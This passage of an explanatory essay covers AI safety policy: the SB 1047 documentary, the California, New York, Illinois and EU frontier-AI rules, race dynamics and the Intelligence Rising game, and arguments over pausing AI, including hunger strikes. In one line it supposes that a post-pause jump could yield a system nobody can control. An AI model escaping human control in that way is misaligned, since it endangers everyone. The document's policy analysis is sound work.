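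The film came out on 5 May 2025. Trazzi had promised funders an impartial, hour-long account, but the finished version ran for 30 minutes. He chose to tell the story of the bill itself, so he left out several criticisms he considered valid, including Weil's argument that the bill was too weak and the view of Leonard Tang, who runs an AI testing company, that governments should regulate applications. According to his *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem*, the film cost $157,000 and had about 20,000 YouTube views, short of his goal of 100,000. The Future of Life Institute, which had supported the bill, contributed $20,000. The film is therefore better as a history of the campaign than as a guide to whether the bill was a good idea.

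After the veto, Newsom set up an expert group co-led by Li, and Wiener drew on its work for SB 53. According to Wiener's office, the new bill turned companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. It left out the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. Newsom signed it in September 2025, although it too covers only the largest models. That suggests he cared more about how demanding the duties were than about which models they applied to.

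### The rules in late 2026

New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The table compares the three with the European rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | August 2025, with enforcement a year later | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
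| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Not required | Not required | Annual independent audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

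The Code of Practice, which Anderljung helped draft as a vice-chair, is voluntary, but a company can sign and follow it to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI has signed, while Meta refused. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the Code and the European Commission's guidelines as the most authoritative reading of the law until a court rules. The Code's provision for independent evaluators partly answers the question Anderljung raised with Trazzi, though a developer can go without them if it can't find suitable ones or can show that its model is as safe as one already assessed.

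The fines in the table punish a company for breaking a rule, such as failing to report an incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. The amount has little to do with the damage, so none of them is a misalignment fine. The heavier duties in Illinois apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue. The European maximum is a share at least fifteen times as large. In the American states, a company may well worry more about the publicity from a violation than about the fine, and people who were harmed would still have to rely on ordinary lawsuits.

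Illinois has gone furthest towards Campos's audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party that the developer must hire. This solves the funding problem Jack Clark raised in 2022, when he thought a government would have to provide the money, but it means that auditors are paid by the companies they judge, as financial auditors are. A compliance audit can also confirm that a company followed its safety plan without establishing that the plan was any good. Campos's standards would be useful for judging the plan itself.

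Brundage has since left OpenAI to found AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent auditing. In a *Scaling Laws* conversation about the weaknesses of the California and New York laws, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AVERI's case for auditing whole organisations instead of individual models. Such an audit could cover a company's use of unreleased systems, which Avin's check at the point of sale would miss. Illinois has taken a step in this direction by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of advanced models (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

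The American laws also test Anderljung's political advice. He had warned that proposals useful only in a world with very powerful AI would be hard to pass, and one of the people Trazzi quoted feared the SB 1047 veto would signal that a bill about catastrophic risk "won't have the political support". Three states have now passed such bills. Their sponsors didn't need to attach them to bias or privacy, but kept the duties close to what leading companies already did, which fits Anderljung's point about incentives. Developers release their models nationwide, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

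Politicians moved faster than Campos expected. Trazzi says Wiener was discussing AI safety in March 2023, and Newsom signed SB 53 two and a half years later, far sooner than the seven years Campos thought public opinion would need. But Campos was writing about national governments, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. His 70% figure was also for much stronger measures, such as requiring companies to train their best models on isolated computers, which no American or European law yet does.

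## Can a race to powerful AI be slowed or paused?

Companies have kept training more advanced models since these interviews, despite open letters, petitions and protests asking them to stop. Anderljung explained to Trazzi why even a cautious developer might hurry, and Avin had watched players do so in his role-playing game. Grace doubted that racing served anyone's interests. Elmore wanted an indefinite global pause, and Trazzi questioned her about it at length before starting his own campaign.

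### Why a careful developer might hurry

The developer Anderljung described to Trazzi cuts back on safety because it distrusts its rival and sees reaching powerful AI first as a way to protect everyone.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose a developer that takes its time has a 5% chance of building a system that causes a catastrophe, and a 50% chance of finishing before its only rival. Rushing raises its chance of finishing first to 80%, but also makes its own system more dangerous. The total risk is then:

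(chance of finishing first × risk from own system) + (chance of finishing second × risk from rival's system)

| Risk from rival's system | Risk from own system if rushed | Total risk if careful | Total risk if rushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17.5% | 14% |
| 10% | 10% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% | 17.5% | 22% |

In the first row, the developer calculates that rushing makes the world safer. But its rival may make the same calculation about the developer. If both rush and are in fact alike, neither gains a lead, and the winner's system carries a 10% risk instead of 5%. In the second row, the developer trusts its rival more, and being careful is the safer choice. Outside audits could therefore slow a race without restricting either company if they showed each that the other was being careful, but they could also confirm the companies' fears about each other.

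### Avin's game

Avin's workshops let people experience this pressure themselves. The idea came from a 2017 visit to Oxford, where he took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI that "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page. He and colleagues at several universities turned it into a structured game, also called *Intelligence Rising*. A session lasts about four hours and usually has four to twelve players.

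In the standard version, two teams play the US and Chinese governments and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the projects on a "technology tree", where basic advances unlock more powerful ones. Each team also has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. Teams commit to their moves without seeing the others', and can keep some of them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice.

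The game generally ends when somebody builds "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A final dice roll then determines whether the system is safe. Teams can prepare by putting effort into safety research, but that leaves them less effort for getting ahead.

In *Shahar Avin on How to Strategically Regulate Advanced AI*, Avin told Trazzi that one could prepare people to regulate AI by teaching them "why cooperation is good and why everyone dying is bad". Most players would accept both points before the game starts, but they learn during play how hard it is to act on them when another team may be working in secret.

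*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarizes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent much time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it until the end or tried to get somebody else to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a chance to wait to the team about to deploy the final system. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players knew about the dangers of AI.

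Finishing second was also dangerous. In quite a few games the trailing team attacked the leader to stop it from deploying, usually because it feared living under a rival's system. A few games ended in nuclear war. Agreements to slow down or build the technology jointly were rare. When the facilitator privately asked each party whether it was complying, usually at least one was cheating. In one example, the Microsoft team signs a treaty against pushing ahead before the safety research is complete, but secretly continues.

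Yet games often went better when players paused development before anyone reached AGI and used the time to check that their systems were safe, though the facilitators thought this "perhaps less realistic". The pauses that worked came before any team had a finished system to give up, and by the last turn nobody would wait with a rival close behind.

The rules produced some of these results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it can't be independent evidence that real companies do. The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper, and they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They found that government players were short of ideas for regulation, but left out the games played after 2023 with a new "policy tree" that listed some options. Most players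 came from Europe or the US, which weakens the finding that China's team was usually at least as careful as America's. Players also had much less to lose from deploying a dangerous system than a real chief executive would.

Still, the games are useful for finding ways a plan might fail. If a treaty collapses among players who sympathise with its aims and gain nothing by cheating, it needs better verification before governments rely on it. How often an outcome occurs in the games doesn't show how often it would occur in the real world, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't claim that it does.

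### Grace and Campos on slowing down

When Trazzi interviewed Grace in 2022, she was working on a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had set out reasons not to slow AI down. She first asked whether AI was an arms race at all. In the usual simplified model, each country is better off building more weapons whatever the other does, so both build them and both end up worse off. But if the winner of an AI race dies too, it no longer follows that each country is better off racing. Grace thought that in more complicated models a country should sometimes race, but often shouldn't.

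In the third row of the table, the developer shouldn't rush. The rival is as reckless as in the first row, but rushing raises the risk from the developer's own system to 20%, so the total risk goes up. Anderljung's developer and Grace could agree on the arithmetic and still reach different decisions, because they disagree about how much risk rushing adds.

Grace's reply became an essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. In notes on the essay, Matuschak describes Grace's central point as a complaint that people worried about AI had come to treat slowing it as impossible or not worth trying. Grace saw a double standard in how they took seriously the prospect of building something like a god, but gave up on persuading people not to build it after thinking of a few obstacles.

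She was still making the argument four years later in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026). She concedes that companies say they are racing and behave as if they are, but argues that going fast may not be good for a company even on selfish grounds. She compares them to chess champions playing fiercely in a place where all the prizes are for checkers, since playing chess doesn't make it a chess tournament. The comparison is persuasive only to people who think the danger is real. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero is in an ordinary commercial race and has good reason to go fast.

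Campos treated the question as a choice for policymakers. The first issue of his newsletter, in spring 2023, followed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest language models, signed by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among many others. Campos compared the pause with shutting such work down altogether and with slowing it for as long as systems kept failing in ways that put society at high risk. He gave several reasons for slowing down that don't depend on a risk of extinction, such as giving office workers time to adapt and lawmakers time to write basic rules. He also listed the difficulties, chiefly that coordination is hard and that China might benefit.

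A six-month pause has a clear end date, but nothing guarantees that anyone will know more about safety by then. A conditional slowdown instead ties its end to results, but someone has to decide which failures count, and the companies will dispute each decision.

### Elmore's pause

The open letter also brought Elmore into the field. She had known about AI risk for ten years through the effective altruism movement, where people generally assumed the public would never understand it. After polls in April 2023 showed strong support for regulating AI, she decided this assumption was wrong. Few others took up the work, so she did it herself.

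In a live Twitter conversation with Trazzi, transcribed by The Inside View as *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore asked governments everywhere to halt work on any AI more advanced than what existed at the time, until researchers could show that going further was safe. Ideally, countries would agree to this through the United Nations, as they did on nuclear non-proliferation. If fifty years went by without progress, she thought the pause should probably become permanent. She would also have welcomed weaker measures, such as licences for AI hardware or emergency powers to shut down a dangerous model, but believed that campaigners would get more of them by asking for a full pause.

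Trazzi sympathised, and his objections were mostly about whether the plan would work. He pointed out that convincing politicians had been far easier in 2023, after ChatGPT, than it would have been in 2019 or 2021, so an early campaigner would mostly have wasted their energy. The same might apply to a pause, and Alexander had described a "surgical" one, timed for when it would do the most good.

Elmore called the idea of perfect timing crazy. She compared it to braking just before a cliff when nobody knows where the cliff is, and said that anyone who could locate the danger that precisely would already have solved much of the problem. Governments also take years to act, so a campaign that waits for the right moment will miss it. She gave the same answer to allies who expected the public to rise up after a "warning shot", an accident frightening enough to change people's minds. She said that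 movements that seem spontaneous usually already have organisers and a network, and that there might be no warning shot before the disaster.

She was right that a campaign needs to exist before the opportunity for it comes, but Trazzi's point about efficiency still holds. If a year's work achieves ten times as much after a warning shot, campaigners should save some of their money and volunteers until then. Trazzi ended up arguing for both starting early and holding some resources back. He thought people who make specific predictions early, as some did about pandemics before Covid, are listened to when the predictions come true.

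Trazzi's second objection was that a pause might cut off useful experiments, because work on AI safety had started to make progress once researchers had large language models to study. Elmore asked whether they had made the progress they needed, and Trazzi said no. He then asked what would happen if nobody trained anything larger than GPT-4 for fifty years. She didn't know, but pointed out that before 2017 only a small, marginal group had worked on safety without building more capable systems, and that the same work might go very differently with the money and attention of the Manhattan Project. It might also show that nobody can make such systems safe, which she thought would be worth finding out first.

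Neither of them mentioned that a pause at GPT-4 would still have left researchers with GPT-4 to study, and they were far from understanding it. The objection is much stronger against a pause starting in 2019.

### Race first, slow down later

Trazzi also tried to reconstruct how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, might justify racing. If OpenAI is two years ahead of everyone else when it gets close to superintelligence, it can decide how much of that lead to use for safety work. A month of work might leave a 10% risk of disaster, and ten months 5%. Or, as Trazzi put it, Altman might have a 90% chance of "becoming God" after waiting a month and a 99% chance after waiting two years. On this reasoning, the best plan is to race as fast as possible and slow down at the end, because only the leader has time to wait.

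Trazzi said the numbers were his guess at someone else's thinking and called this the optimistic case. Elmore didn't go through the numbers. She answered that the companies had won over the people who used to worry about them, and had persuaded those people that safety means building a model and then testing it, which requires making the model before anyone knows it is safe.

Avin's games suggest a more direct objection. More than one team often reached the final technology on the same turn, so none had a lead that would let it wait, and the teams that could have waited didn't. The plan also intensifies the race, since every rival that hears of it has to move faster. A two-year lead looks optimistic now that the best Chinese models are only months behind.

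### China and the overhang

A listener called Yaroslav asked whether the US should pause if China didn't. Elmore said it should, and argued that refusing to pause because China might not amounts to choosing to "die earlier". She expected the US, as the leader, to have to pause first, and thought China might be developing AI mainly to keep up. She said the Chinese government also had its own reason to be cautious, since it needs to control what chatbots say about the Communist Party, but added that she had no special knowledge of China.

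Trazzi recalled that China was the only country to mention a possible pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI. He saw that a cynic would accuse China of suggesting a pause because it is behind and wants to catch up, just as people accuse OpenAI of asking for regulation because it is ahead and wants to shut out competitors.

Elmore's "die earlier" argument works if an American system would be as deadly as a Chinese one. The developer Anderljung describes believes its own system would be safer, and on that view a one-sided pause lets the wrong people take the final step. Because the US lead is down to months, a one-sided pause of a year would probably put China ahead unless it slowed down too. The case for the US pausing first therefore depends mostly on whether China would follow, which was the part Elmore knew least about.

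Trazzi raised the *hardware overhang* last. During a pause, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms, but nobody may use them to train a more advanced model. When the pause ends, developers can use everything at once. The compute behind leading models had been doubling about every six months, so if chip production kept pace, a three-year pause would allow a 64-fold jump, or six doublings. Without the pause, researchers could have learned from the failures of several models in between. In the worst case, the pause would lead to a system that nobody can control.

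Elmore called algorithmic improvement the most serious technical objection to a pause. A cap on compute would become outdated, as the legal thresholds do, so she wanted the authorities to monitor algorithms too, although that is harder. She was less worried about chips. She said that training runs were their main use and that orders would fall without those runs, since there are "only so many Pixar movies" to make. Trazzi suggested that engineers might design better chips on paper and have them in production within months of the pause ending. Elmore's understanding was that chipmakers are short of manufacturing ability, not designs.

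Her answer about demand no longer holds up well, because companies also buy chips to run finished models for their customers, and a ban on training wouldn't stop those purchases. But the jump happens only if governments lift the limit all at once. They could instead raise it one doubling at a time and test the models at each step. This would restore most of the gradual experience that, according to the objection, a pause would destroy. Controls on chip sales would help keep anyone from jumping ahead in the meantime.

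### Trazzi's hunger strike

Trazzi asked whether protesters should return to OpenAI's office day after day until the company gave in. Elmore thought that even "one person showing up at OpenAI for a long enough time" could help by making jobs there less attractive. Trazzi doubted that because he thought stigma might just make the employees angry.

Twenty months later, in September 2025, he began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London in support of Guido Reichstadter, who was on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. On the fourth day, Trazzi (2025) said in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* that he feared models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were close to having dangerous capabilities. In his statement in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he said companies were racing towards systems that put everyone's lives at risk, and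 that "we are in an emergency".

Trazzi had pressed Elmore for a smaller, more specific demand than pausing everything. He now asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. He planned to stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted. Particle News' *Hunger strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind push for coordinated pause* reported that DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The article described the demand as a halt to new releases, which is a weaker demand because a company that stops only releases can keep building more powerful models for its own use.

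The condition addresses the problem Anderljung described. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a rival it distrusts, but it gives up nothing by promising to stop if everyone else does. The pause could begin if every company made the promise, but one refusal would release them all. The promise also doesn't cover how companies would check on each other or when they could start again. A critic wrote online that companies would almost certainly never all agree unless the US government told them to, and that Trazzi should have asked DeepMind to call for that.

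Elmore would probably have agreed with the critic. She wanted an unconditional pause that depended on governments, and had told Trazzi that she would endorse only a democratic government stopping AI progress. She had tried making modest requests of companies but found them "very performative" because she knew the companies would refuse. She also kept Pause AI away from disruption and stunts, though she accepted that another group might use them well. Trazzi's demand is easier to meet than hers, but a company could meet it without changing anything.

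In January 2026 Trazzi released a 22-minute documentary about the strike. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, Trazzi (2026) offered the film as his answer to a sceptic and said the protest had won support from DeepMind employees. The protest gained press coverage and private sympathy, but these fell well short of the statement he had asked for.

Calls for a slowdown spread in 2026, including inside the AI industry. In July, employees of AI companies petitioned the US government to help bring one about (Euronews, *The people building AI now want governments to slow down*, 2026). By September, the companies' own calls were growing louder, according to Euronews' *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown* (2026). On 17 September, protesters held a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside the Dreamforce technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce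 in San Francisco*, 2026). The rally's name echoes the title of Trazzi's film, but that doesn't show that he organised it.

Pause IA called a march in Paris for 14 November to demand an international treaty. The planned route ran from the American embassy to the Chinese one (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*). This demand is closer to what Elmore had asked for than to Trazzi's request outside DeepMind, because it is directed at the two governments that would have to enforce a pause.
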